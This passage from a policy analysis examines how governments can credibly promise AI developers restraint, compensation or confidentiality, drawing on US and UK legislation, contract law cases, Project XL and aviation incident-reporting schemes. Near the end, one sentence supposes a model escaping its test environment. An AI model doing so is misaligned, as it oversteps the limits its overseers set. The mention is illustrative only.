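The result can be partly reconciled with the threat model, because inspection is also a threat. A company that expects an inspector to find its violations has a reason to fix them. The study therefore supports steady scrutiny of all companies over a warning letter to one, and Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation cannot replace ordinary enforcement. For AI, regular testing of all frontier models would probably work better than a private call from a minister to a developer that has just had an accident.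 But such testing requires powers and staff that a government with only a voluntary programme may not have.

### Promising restraint and threatening law at the same time

A company's reason to perform comes from the difference that its performance makes to the chance of a law. Let p₁ be the probability of a law if the company meets the agreed standard and p₀ the probability if it does not. Meeting the standard is then worthwhile if

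V ≤ (p₀ − p₁)L

If the legislature will probably act whatever the company does, so that both probabilities are 60%, the threat gives the company no reason to accept a costly voluntary duty. The same is true if the legislature will never act. If failure would bring a 60% chance of a law and success only 5%, the threat makes a duty costing up to 55 worth accepting. The scheme therefore needs both the threat, which raises p₀, and the promise of restraint, which lowers p₁.

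Both commitments must therefore depend on whether firms meet the same stated standard. A ministry could publish a draft law on outside testing and announce that it will introduce the law if any of the ten largest developers has not passed an independent audit by a given date. It would also promise to wait two years before reconsidering if all ten pass. Denmark's carbon tax scheme went further by applying the condition to each firm separately, so that no firm could rely on the efforts of others.

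Such a condition may lead companies to concentrate on whatever the audit measures and neglect other risks. If officials also reserve loosely defined emergency powers, p₁ rises again and companies have less reason to perform. The threat also has to come from someone who can carry it out. A minister with a parliamentary majority can usually get a bill passed, while an American president cannot, and an agency is even less able to.

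### The United States after the 2026 elections

The White House Accord has no such condition. It states that turning its steps into law may make sense over time, but does not specify what would lead the president to seek a law or refrain from one. In late September 2026, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that before the midterm elections he said he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority.

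The administration has opposed some laws more actively. In February 2026 it told a leader of Utah's Senate that it considered a Republican legislator's bill on frontier AI "unfixable", and the bill died in that chamber, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). But the president has not ruled out all legislation. In its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the White House asked Congress to require AI platforms to check users' ages, and the administration has called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard.

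The strongest candidate for a federal backstop is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of duty, each including those below it:

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious safety incidents |
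| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in 36 months | Publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks; undergo a yearly independent audit |
| Very large | The same, with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier to assess continually whether its safeguards are adequate |

A company could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The commerce secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Disobeying the suspension could bring penalties of up to $10 million a day.

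The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would also bind the government. Provisional emergency orders would lapse after 45 days and final ones after 90, and the secretary would have to justify an order at a hearing if the developer requested one. No other federal official could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials would have 180 days to write the main rules. They could raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them, and a change could not take effect until 180 days after publication. A company might reasonably prefer the bill to the export controls that the Commerce Department imposed on Anthropic's models in June, since it could at least read the conditions in advance.

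As introduced, the bill also offered companies something they wanted by barring states from imposing new duties on audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk. This could weaken the bill as a threat, because a developer that already had to satisfy several states might save money under a single federal law and would then have little reason to take voluntary steps to avoid one.

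The bill has since become less attractive to industry. In November 2026 Trahan proposed letting states keep laws that protect people more than the federal one would, according to *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026), which added that the full new text was not yet public. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that she may proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors. It would probably cost companies more than the original, but losing Obernolte, its Republican author, could make it less likely to pass.

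Congress made little progress on AI legislation before the elections. None of the 11 AI bills that House committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reported that the Senate left for its pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive package. If Congress doesn't pass the FRONTIER Act before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

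The November elections improved the prospects for legislation. Democrats won at least 259 House seats, against 173 for the Republicans, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Some Republicans also support mandatory rules for frontier developers.

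The president could still veto a bill. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. If every member voted and all Democrats were in favour, they would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Even without a veto, they would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) predicts an "uphill battle", partly because Congress moves much more slowly than AI.

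The president's position strongly affects how believable the threat of regulation is. Suppose a company thinks the House is 90% likely to pass a bill and the Senate 50% likely to follow. If the company thinks the president is 30% likely to sign it, the overall chance of a law is about 14%. If it thinks he is 80% likely to sign, the chance rises to 36%. These numbers are only illustrative, but Trump's resistance to legislation seems to weaken the threat behind his own Accord.

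Companies may still keep to the Accord because their customers want safe products, or because they fear lawsuits, state laws or more accidents. The threat of a federal law gives them little additional reason to do so, since their compliance may have little effect on whether one passes. Trump has not promised to support a law if companies fail to comply, and the Democrats have not promised to drop one if they do comply.

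### Britain's missing bill

A British government with a majority in the House of Commons does not face a presidential veto. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. After it won, it included a plan to seek suitable legislation in that July's King's Speech, which sets out the government's programme. More than two years later, ministers were still struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address, according to Breese (2026), *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*.

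On 12 October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said, "We will legislate wherever necessary." He did not explain what would make it necessary. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that favours stronger regulation, criticised his announcement for containing no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on AI developers (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). A company that wanted to avoid a law would not have learned from the announcement what to do, or by when.

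The government has since moved towards legislation by a less direct route. It planned to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before the House of Lords, to cover the reporting and review of serious AI incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Later that month, Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that ministers had tabled a clause giving them very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the Lords, separately proposed amendments on statutory powers for UK AISI (Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*).

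In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that the UK still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. It identified ten gaps, including the lack of powers to demand access to a model or halt its deployment. It warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when UK AISI and a company disagree about safety. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, had acknowledged that the existing approach might not always be sufficient, and was due to tell another committee on 30 November that frontier AI brought "huge risks" (Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026)).

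A British threat also has less force because most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. The Trump administration blocked foreign testing bodies' access to leading US models for a time, and UK AISI had only recently resumed testing them when Narayan spoke. If it blocked access again, a British law could make an American company choose between its own government and the British market. A power to inspect would strengthen the UK's bargaining position, but broad discretion over its use would not by itself give developers a reason to cooperate. Ministers would also have to commit to using the power less on companies that met a published standard.

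## Can a government legally bind itself?

A government can seldom bind itself to keep a policy unchanged, but it can often commit to paying compensation if it breaks a promise. In 1996, the US Supreme Court held the federal government liable to three savings banks after Congress abolished an accounting rule that regulators had promised them, though the new law stayed in force. To be entitled to such compensation, a company needs a contract with an official who has the authority to make it. Most US commitments to AI companies are made through executive orders, memoranda and announcements, which later officials can reverse with few legal consequences. Relief from state AI laws, which OpenAI requested from the White House in 2025, is even harder to promise because it generally requires an act of Congress.

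### What it takes to undo a commitment

The table compares the main instruments under US law.

| Instrument | How the government can undo it | What a disappointed partner can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | By changing its mind | Nothing |
| Memorandum of understanding | Usually by giving notice | Usually nothing, if the text says it is not binding |
| Executive order | By issuing another order | Nothing under the order itself |
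| Agency rule | By proposing a new rule, taking comments and giving reasons | A court order cancelling an unlawful repeal, but rarely money |
| Research agreement | By giving notice, under its own terms | Sometimes damages |
| Contract | By breaking it or using a termination clause | Damages |
| Statute | By passing another statute | Nothing for the repeal alone |

A document's title does not determine which row it belongs in. American courts treat a memorandum as a contract if both sides meant it to bind them, each gave something, and the official had authority to sign. A developer that wants an enforceable promise should therefore check whether the official has that authority and whether the text disclaims legal effect.

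Research agreements are the hardest to classify. Under a 1986 law, federal laboratories can sign cooperative research agreements with companies, contributing staff, equipment and facilities but no money. Either side can usually leave. But in *Spectrum Sciences v. United States* (2008), the Court of Federal Claims held the Air Force liable for disclosing a company's proprietary data in breach of such an agreement, so these agreements can give a company more legal protection than a memorandum.

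Courts sometimes protect people who have relied on an informal policy. DACA, a programme that rested on a memorandum, shielded from deportation people who had come to the United States as children. In 2020 the Supreme Court set aside the first Trump administration's decision to end DACA because officials had not properly considered how people had come to depend on the programme. The government could still try again with better reasons.

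A statute is the hardest instrument to undo, but it gives companies no general right to keep the law unchanged. Courts presume that a statute sets policy rather than creating a contract with those it benefits.

### The clause at the end of the executive order

Presidents of both parties routinely end executive orders with a clause saying that the order creates no enforceable rights. Ronald Reagan's 1981 order on regulatory review had one. The version in section 5(c) of the June 2026 order rules out any "right or benefit, substantive or procedural", enforceable "at law or in equity".

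Each phrase rules out a different claim. A developer cannot rely on the order to claim a substantive right, such as confidentiality, or a procedural right, such as having agencies design the testing framework with developers. "At law" traditionally refers to claims for damages, and "in equity" to court orders such as injunctions. The clause covers claims against the United States, its agencies, its staff and "any other person", which would include an outside contractor who helped to test a model.

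Section 5(a) of the Federal Register text adds that nothing in the order impairs an agency's legal authority. A regulator that learns of a failed safeguard through the testing scheme therefore keeps whatever power it had to act on that information.

However, the clause removes only rights that the order itself might have created. If an agency signs a contract with a developer under the testing framework, the developer can sue on the contract, and trade secret statutes still apply. The White House has not published the framework, so outsiders cannot tell whether it includes such contracts.

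### The banks that sued over a broken promise

In the early 1980s, hundreds of American savings and loan associations, known as thrifts, were failing. The federal corporation that insured their deposits did not have enough money to close them all. By 1985 its reserves had fallen to $4.55 billion, and regulators estimated that closing every insolvent thrift would cost $15.8 billion. Regulators instead persuaded healthy thrifts and outside investors to take over failing ones. More than 300 such mergers took place between 1980 and 1986, compared with 48 liquidations, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996).

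Regulators promised buyers favourable accounting as the main inducement. A buyer could treat the amount by which a failing thrift's debts exceeded its assets as an asset, called supervisory goodwill, and count it towards the reserves the law required.

Suppose a healthy thrift has assets of $500 million and debts of $480 million, leaving $20 million of capital. It takes over a failing thrift with assets of $80 million and debts of $100 million. Without goodwill, the combined business has assets and debts of $580 million each, so its capital is zero. If it can count the failing thrift's $20 million shortfall as goodwill, its assets rise to $600 million and its capital is $20 million, or 3.3% of assets, just above the 3% minimum that applied from 1982.

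In 1989 Congress stopped thrifts from counting goodwill in this way. Three thrifts that had relied on the promise sued. Regulators had seized and liquidated two of them for having too little capital, and the third had avoided seizure only by raising private money.

Seven of the nine justices held that the government had broken its contracts and owed damages, but they did not question Congress's power to change the rules. Government lawyers had raised two main defences, both of which matter to any company that bargains with the state.

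One was the unmistakability doctrine, under which a government surrenders its sovereign power only if the contract makes this unmistakably clear. Justice Souter, writing for four justices on this point, thought the doctrine did not apply because the regulators had agreed to bear the loss if the law changed, rather than promising that it would stay the same. Paying damages, he reasoned, would not stop Congress from legislating. Justice Scalia, writing for three, found this distinction unconvincing because almost every contract about future conduct makes someone liable for not performing it. He applied the doctrine and concluded that the promise was clear enough to satisfy it.

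The government also relied on the sovereign acts doctrine, which excuses it from liability when a "public and general" law happens to prevent it from performing a contract. In *Horowitz v. United States* (1925), for example, the government owed nothing to a silk buyer whose shipment it had delayed through a general embargo on rail freight. Souter and two other justices thought the 1989 law was different because one of its substantial effects was to release the government from its own bad bargains. Souter and three other justices also concluded that even a general law would not excuse the breach, because everyone had known the rules might change and the contracts were partly meant to settle who would bear that risk. Scalia thought the doctrine added little to ordinary contract law, according to the Federalist Society's *United States v. Winstar*.

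Because the justices divided on the reasoning, a company would be wise to draft a contract that satisfies both Souter's and Scalia's opinions. The contract could state that the agency will compensate the developer if a change in the law prevents the agency from deleting test results. This clause would suit Souter because it leaves Congress free to change the law, and it should also satisfy Scalia if the wording is clear. A clause stating that the agency will handle results "in accordance with applicable law" would probably leave the risk of a legal change with the developer.

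The decision offers limited protection even to companies with good contracts. Damages could not restore the thrifts that regulators had closed, and the ruling on liability came seven years after the law changed. Companies also cannot expect compensation for everything they hoped to gain. In a later thrift case, the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for such claims, agreed that legislation removing promised benefits breached the government's duty of good faith, but it upheld a ruling that limited damages to the amount available under the original contract.

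### Mistaken officials and missing money

Charles Richmond, a retired Navy welder on a disability pension, asked a Navy personnel office how much he could earn without losing it. Staff described an old rule that Congress had since tightened. He took extra work as a school bus driver, earned too much and lost six months of payments, worth $3,993. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), the Supreme Court refused to make the government pay, because the Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only when a statute authorises it, even if an official's mistaken advice led to the claim.

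The Court left open the possibility that an official's misconduct could bind the government in some other kind of case, but noted that it had reversed every such finding it had reviewed. If a developer's contact at CAISI wrongly assured it that a federal grant would cover its testing costs, the developer would most likely have to pay them itself.

Even an accurate and well-meaning official cannot promise money that Congress has not provided. The Antideficiency Act forbids federal employees from spending or committing more than Congress has appropriated, or committing money before Congress appropriates it, unless another law allows it. A knowing and wilful violation is a crime. An agency therefore usually cannot guarantee funding for ten evaluators three years from now, or offer to cover any loss a developer suffers from a leak. This is why the June order makes its implementation depend on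 appropriations.

The Act also makes it tempting for agencies to offer companies benefits other than money. Favourable accounting cost the thrift regulators no cash at the time, and an AI agency with a small budget can likewise offer leniency or faster review without asking Congress for money. The government may have to pay damages later, but these usually come from a permanent federal fund, so neither the official who made the promise nor the one who broke it has to find the money.

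### England and the European Union

English courts were once less willing than the court in *Winstar* to hold a government to its promises. During the First World War, when Britain was detaining neutral ships in its ports, the Swedish owners of the *Amphitrite* obtained an assurance from British officials that the ship could leave if at least 60% of its cargo was approved goods. The officials kept their word on one voyage but refused to let the ship leave on the next. In *The Amphitrite* (1921), Mr Justice Rowlatt held that the owners had no claim for damages, because the government cannot by contract restrict its freedom to act on matters that concern the welfare of the state. He made an exception for commercial contracts.

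If an English court treated a promise about frontier AI as a matter of national security, the developer could be in much the same position as the Swedish shipowners. But public law now offers another route, the doctrine of legitimate expectation. Pamela Coughlan, who was severely disabled, moved into a care home in 1993 after the local health authority promised that she and a few other patients could live there for as long as they chose. Five years later the authority decided to close the home. In 1999 the Court of Appeal held that breaking the promise would be unfair enough to be an abuse of power, and that no overriding public interest justified it.

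Coughlan's case was unusually strong because the promise was explicit, only a few people had received it, and keeping it would mainly cost the authority money. A minister's statement to a whole industry that regulation will be "proportionate" has none of these features. Unlike the court in *Winstar*, an English court does not normally award damages for a disappointed expectation, but it may cancel the decision and make officials reconsider or keep the promise. Parliament can override the expectation by passing an act.

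EU law also protects legitimate expectations. A company claiming this protection must show that an authorised body gave it precise, unconditional and consistent assurances that complied with the law. Signatories of the European Commission's AI code would struggle to show this for the Commission's promise of a lenient first year, because the Commission worded the promise more firmly on one web page than on another.

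*Mulder* (1988), a case about milk quotas, is closer to the position of a company that volunteers and is then penalised for it. In the 1970s the European Community paid farmers to stop selling milk for five years. While some were still taking part, it introduced quotas based on recent production, which left them with no quota when they returned. The Court of Justice held that a farmer whom the Community had encouraged to stop could expect not to face restrictions that affected him specifically because he had taken part. It later held that the Community had to compensate farmers who had been given no quota at all. By analogy, the EU might be free to regulate all AI developers more strictly, but not to write a rule that penalised those that had disclosed failures under a voluntary programme.

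### Project XL

In March 1995 the Clinton administration announced Project XL, short for "excellence and leadership". The EPA offered companies relief from particular environmental rules if they agreed to achieve better results than the rules required. It wanted 50 experiments and planned to apply the successful ones more widely. No statute explicitly authorized these bargains, and EPA staff joked, "If it isn't illegal, it isn't XL" (Steinzor 1996, *Regulatory Reinvention and Project XL*).

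A misunderstanding about the EPA's powers caused trouble in Project XL from the start. Lund (2000), the EPA official who managed the programme, recalled talk of throwing "the rule book away", which led many companies to think the agency could set aside statutes. It could change only its own regulations and how it used its discretion. Some companies asked for many exemptions. The paper company Weyerhaeuser's draft agreement contained ten pages of them, including one from future state and local fees for its waste.

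The EPA at first planned to use its enforcement discretion by promising not to act against a company that broke an ordinary rule but kept to its XL agreement. This did not reassure companies, because American environmental statutes let private citizens sue polluters, and the EPA's promise did not bind local residents or competitors. A company could invest in a new process with the agency's approval and still be sued for breaking the rule that the agency had agreed to overlook.

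Companies wanted Congress to authorise the programme and protect them. The EPA instead used its existing powers. The parties recorded their intentions in a Final Project Agreement, and the regulators then put the important terms into instruments with legal force, such as permits, variances, or site-specific rules. According to Lund, opponents could still challenge the project or the EPA, but the company was safe because it was complying with the law that applied to it.

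Steinzor was not satisfied with rules for single sites. Such a rule might give the public only 30 days to comment in writing on a deal that the company and the agency had already negotiated, and a court could still strike it down if the EPA had assembled the evidence for it hurriedly. She also thought that exemptions for chosen companies could disadvantage their competitors. She proposed that regulators normally commit themselves for only five years, so that participants could not indefinitely escape rules on newly discovered hazards.

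Intel's semiconductor plant in Chandler, Arizona, was one of the programme's successes. The EPA's *Intel Corporation* describes an agreement that replaced the limits on individual sources of air emissions with a single cap for the plant. Intel agreed to keep the whole site's emissions of five types of pollutant, including those from any factory it added later, low enough for the site to count as a minor source. It could then change its production lines without asking permission each time. Lund reported that this eliminated between 30 and 50 permit reviews a year and avoided delays that would have cost millions of dollars.

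The state environmental department, the county air pollution bureau and the city joined the EPA in making commitments to Intel. All three agreed to provide a more flexible process. Intel therefore had less reason to fear that a regulator outside the agreement would undo it. Developers ran that risk in 2026 when they dealt with CAISI alone.

A project at 3M's plant in Minnesota failed. The company wanted a similar cap, along with credit for pollution controls it had installed voluntarily. Environmental groups objected that actual emissions might rise while staying within the permitted level. The EPA and 3M worked out a complicated test of whether the plant was doing better than it would have under the ordinary rules, but 3M balked at making the test enforceable and withdrew as a permit deadline approached. The company wanted a firm commitment from the government without giving an equally firm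 one in return.

The programme grew slowly. The EPA had hoped to reach an agreement within six months of accepting a proposal, but the first ones took more than a year. By August 1996 it had provisionally accepted 13 proposals from industrial sites. Two years later, nine projects were running and twenty were in development, according to the EPA. Lund counted about 50 by 2000, but many of these had yet to start. She reported that all seven of the projects that had run for over a year were meeting or exceeding their commitments. This was the EPA's assessment of its own programme, and companies that volunteered for scrutiny were probably already better performers.

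The EPA did use lessons from Weyerhaeuser's project in national rules for pulp and paper mills, and it adopted one of 3M's ideas for makers of magnetic tape. But Congress never passed the general authority that industry had asked for, and the EPA eventually stopped taking new proposals. The legal instruments were more durable than the programme, but not permanent. In 2000 the EPA changed its waste regulations to allow an IBM project in Vermont, and in 2008 it withdrew the change through another final rule (EPA, *IBM Semiconductor Manufacturing Facility in Essex Junction, VT, Under Project XL*, 2008).

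### Can a president offer relief from state AI laws?

In March 2025 OpenAI proposed a bargain somewhat like Project XL. Companies would voluntarily give the federal government access to their models, and in exchange the administration would consider relieving them of state AI rules (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI Asks White House to Shield AI From State Rules*, 2025). Companies that worked with the federal AI Safety Institute could receive liability protections, including pre-emption of state rules on frontier model security (Silicon UK, *OpenAI Argues Case For AI-Friendly US Rules*). By OpenAI's count, state legislators had introduced 781 AI bills that year.

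Pre-emption means that federal law overrides state law. It normally requires a statute, or a rule from an agency that Congress has given authority over the subject. A president's policy is neither, and no statute gives any agency general authority over the safety of frontier models. As with Project XL, the federal executive could promise not to enforce its own rules, but it could not stop a state attorney general from enforcing state rules.

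President Trump's December 2025 order used powers he did have. It told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify state laws that conflicted with national policy and withhold some broadband funding from those states, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a draft statement that federal law already overrode some state AI laws to the extent they conflicted with it. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the agency had no such authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

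None of these measures is a statute, but they may have had some effect. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its AI Act with a version that EPIC considered much weaker, before any court had ruled on the Justice Department's and xAI's lawsuits against the original act. How much the lawsuits contributed is unclear, since Colorado may have had its own reasons to revise the law.

The courts may not hear some of the federal government's challenges to state laws. In October 2026 a judge dismissed its lawsuit against Michigan's ban on selling eggs from caged hens. She held that a state law's conflict with federal law does not by itself injure the federal government, according to Michigan Public's *Federal lawsuit against Michigan's cage-free egg law thrown out by judge* (2026). The Justice Department may appeal, and an AI case could differ. The state's poultry farmers welcomed the decision because they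 had already spent millions of dollars converting their barns. AI companies that have paid to comply with a state law might have mixed feelings about a federal promise to remove it.

A company can avoid this difficulty by suing on its own behalf, since it bears the cost of complying. When xAI challenged Minnesota's ban on AI tools that generate nude images of real people, the Justice Department filed a statement supporting the company, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). xAI relied on freedom of speech, not pre-emption. In September the court refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited too long to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, and xAI appealed (AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026)). The executive can deliver federal support in court, but that support does not guarantee the result.

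In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that it considered too burdensome, which suggests that it knew its own powers were not enough. The Senate had rejected an earlier, broad proposal by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026). In June Obernolte and Trahan circulated a draft bill that would have barred states from regulating how companies build AI systems and required audits of the largest developers, with both provisions expiring after three years (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026)). They then introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act. Trahan now wants to let states keep stricter laws, which would leave OpenAI with little of the relief it requested.

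Opposition from the states comes from both parties. In September 2026 a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general asked Congress to prohibit pre-emption (Crowell & Moring, *State AG News*, 2026). Florida, under a Republican governor, had sued OpenAI in June and later asked a court to bar the company from developing new models without safety guardrails (Hindustan Times, *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*). In November Democrats won full control of six more state governments, according to Lau and colleagues.

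The administration never formally accepted OpenAI's bargain, so it has not broken a promise to the company. But the federal government is now testing models from several developers, while Congress has not provided the relief that OpenAI wanted in return. The June 2026 order offers no protection from state law to developers that share a model. The executive can only promise to try to secure this protection, so a company that values it could ask for access to begin only once Congress has passed it. OpenAI had less leverage to ask for this because it had already signed a testing agreement in 2024.

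### Should a government be able to tie its successors' hands?

Voters expect a new government to be able to change policy. If an outgoing administration could guarantee AI developers ten years without new safety rules, it would take the decision away from successors who might know much more about the dangers. The thrift crisis shows how costly a bad promise can be. Looser capital rules and accounting devices hid the industry's losses and let weak thrifts keep growing, and one estimate put the public cost at $140 billion through 1995. Congress had good reason to end those practices, whatever regulators had promised.

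Compensation can protect the partner without preventing the change. It also makes cooperation easier to justify. The developer in the earlier example, which stood to gain $2 million or lose $8 million by disclosing a flaw, had to be 80% sure that officials would keep their word. If a contract guaranteed it $6 million if they did not, its net loss would be only $2 million, and it would need to be 50% sure.

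Delay weakens this protection considerably. If the developer had to wait seven years for the $6 million, and discounted it by 10% for each year, it would be worth about $2.9 million to the developer at the time of the breach. The developer would then need to be about 72% sure. Money is also a poor substitute for some losses. A court can estimate the cost of a delayed release more easily than the harm from a leaked method of defeating a model's safeguards, which criminals might use for years.

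Compensation still limits a later government's freedom. A legislature may put off a rule it would otherwise pass if the compensation would be large, and taxpayers pay for a promise they may never have heard of. An administration could even sign expensive contracts in its last months to discourage its successor from regulating. A government could reduce these problems by publishing the contract, having it expire after a few years, as Steinzor suggested, and capping compensation at what the company had spent in reliance on it. The contract could also exempt the government from paying when it changed course to prevent an imminent threat to life.

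## What must a government promise before companies report failures and share secrets?

A government usually needs to promise that it will keep reports secret, store them safely and limit how officials use them. Some companies also want protection from lawsuits before they share anything. US aviation regulators have made several of these promises in writing since the 1970s, but they offer no leniency to anyone who breaks a rule on purpose. AI developers have much less to rely on. In October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force told them to report incidents promptly, but press accounts of its statements mention no limit on how officials may use the reports.

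### Four protections

| Protection | Risk it reduces | Risk it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | A competitor, journalist or criminal asks the government for the report and gets it | Officials can still act on what they read |
| Use limitation | A regulator uses the report as evidence against the company that wrote it | Victims and customers can still sue |
| Protection from liability | Somebody sues the company for sharing the information, or for the failure itself | A leak can still damage its business |
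| Security | A hacker or dishonest official steals the report | Officials can still release it lawfully |

In the earlier disclosure calculation, each protection either makes harm to the company less likely or reduces the harm if it happens.

Narrow protection from liability covers only the act of sharing information, so that a bank can pass on details of a cyberattack without facing a privacy lawsuit. Broader protection covers the failure itself, which may leave injured people without compensation. The two are easy to confuse when a company asks for "liability protection".

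Security matters even when every official is honest. In January 2024 an intruder broke into an online system at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that held chemical companies' assessments of their own weak points. The agency had encrypted the files and found no sign that anyone had taken them. But it still held them six months after Congress had let the programme that collected them expire. A company that hands over something equally sensitive might reasonably ask the government to commit to a date for deleting it.

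### How pilots report mistakes to NASA

In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance. Another airline's crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake weeks earlier, but that airline had warned only its own pilots. According to *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the pilots' association AOPA, the investigation exposed a lack of information-sharing and led to a national reporting programme. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates pilots, started the programme in 1975 and soon asked NASA, a space agency that cannot fine pilots or suspend their licences, to run it.

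The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out how NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) works:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or anyone else describes a safety problem on a form and sends it to NASA. A strip on the form carries the person's name and contact details.
2. NASA staff screen the report. If it describes a crime, they send it to the Justice Department and the FAA. If it describes an accident, they send it to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes, and to the FAA. They leave the names in both.
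3. For other reports, staff may contact the person for more detail. They then stamp the strip with the time and return it as a receipt, keeping no copy.
4. Staff delete anything else that could identify the people involved. They pass urgent hazards to the FAA after removing these details, and publish periodic findings.

An FAA regulation bars the agency from using these reports in enforcement, except where they concern crimes or accidents. The FAA can still pursue a violation that it learns about another way, such as from a controller. It may then record that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if four conditions are met. The violation must have been inadvertent. It must not have involved a crime or accident, or shown that the pilot was unqualified. The FAA must not have found the pilot in violation in the previous five years. Finally,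 the pilot must be able to prove, with the stamped strip, that he or she sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or within ten days of when he or she became aware of it or should have.

A pilot with a clean record who drifts from an assigned altitude through inattention can avoid a penalty by reporting the error. Reporting a deliberate deviation does not prevent a penalty, although the FAA still may not use the report itself as evidence.

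The promise to waive penalties is legally weaker than the ban on using reports, because the ban is a regulation and the waiver is in an advisory circular, which the FAA says lacks the force of law. Pilots seem to trust both promises, since AOPA says they often file reports to obtain the waiver. The FAA also says that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management. This is the agency's own claim, but a pilot it had punished because of a confidential report would have had good reason to complain.

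NASA also tries to keep its staff independent. The staff are retired controllers, retired mechanics, and active or retired pilots. NASA does not let analysts or managers hold continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline.

### Why several airline programmes lapsed

The ASRS waiver covers only FAA penalties, so an employer can still dismiss a pilot who admits a mistake. Aviation Safety Action Programs (ASAPs), which began at American Airlines in 1994, were meant to address both FAA penalties and discipline by the employer. The airline, the employees' union and the FAA sign a memorandum, and a committee with one representative from each decides whether to accept a report into the programme and what correction to recommend, such as retraining. There were 172 of these memoranda by January 2009, according to *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits* (2009), an audit by the US Department of Transportation's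 Office of Inspector General.

By then four airlines' programmes for pilots had stopped. Delta's ended in December 2006, and those at American, Comair and US Airways lapsed in late 2008. The disputes were mostly between airlines and pilots. NBC DFW reported that the union at American accused the company of using the programme to discipline captains for inadvertent lapses. Elsewhere, airlines and pilots disagreed about whether an airline could punish a pilot for a reported event that it had also learned about independently. Some pilots regarded extra training or a flight test as punishment too, which would make it hard for any programme to correct a problem without breaking its promise not to punish.

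The FAA had set each programme to expire after two years unless the airline, the union and the FAA all agreed to renew it, according to AeroSafety World's *Rebuilding ASAP* (2009). A union unhappy about discipline could therefore end a programme by not signing the renewal, and so could an airline.

Delta's programme returned in January 2009 after an absence of more than two years. The FAA had urged the two sides to settle, and they adopted a revised programme resembling the one at Northwest, which had just merged with Delta. The FAA then pressed US Airways and American to follow, according to ISHN's *Delta rejoins Aviation Safety Action Program* (2009). By May, US Airways had signed a new memorandum and American was in the process of signing one.

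People in the industry disagreed about whether to keep the two-year renewals. Billy Nolen, a safety manager at American, thought the problems would probably not have come up without them. Rory Kay, safety chairman of the Air Line Pilots Association, wanted to keep some form of renewal because the programmes depended on trust, which new people had to build again. Both may be right, because a fixed expiry date gives the weaker party some leverage but also makes the reporting system a bargaining chip in disputes about other things.

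The lapses also matter for AI. An engineer who notices that a model has escaped its test environment may worry more about losing their job than about the company's legal position. A government promise to the company would do little to reassure them.

### What the FAA may pass on

The ASRS protects reports by keeping names from the regulator, the FAA. When the FAA does receive identifiable information, it can rely on a separate rule, Part 193. It issued the rule in June 2001 to encourage people to volunteer safety and security information (FAA's *Protection of Voluntarily Submitted Information* (2001)).

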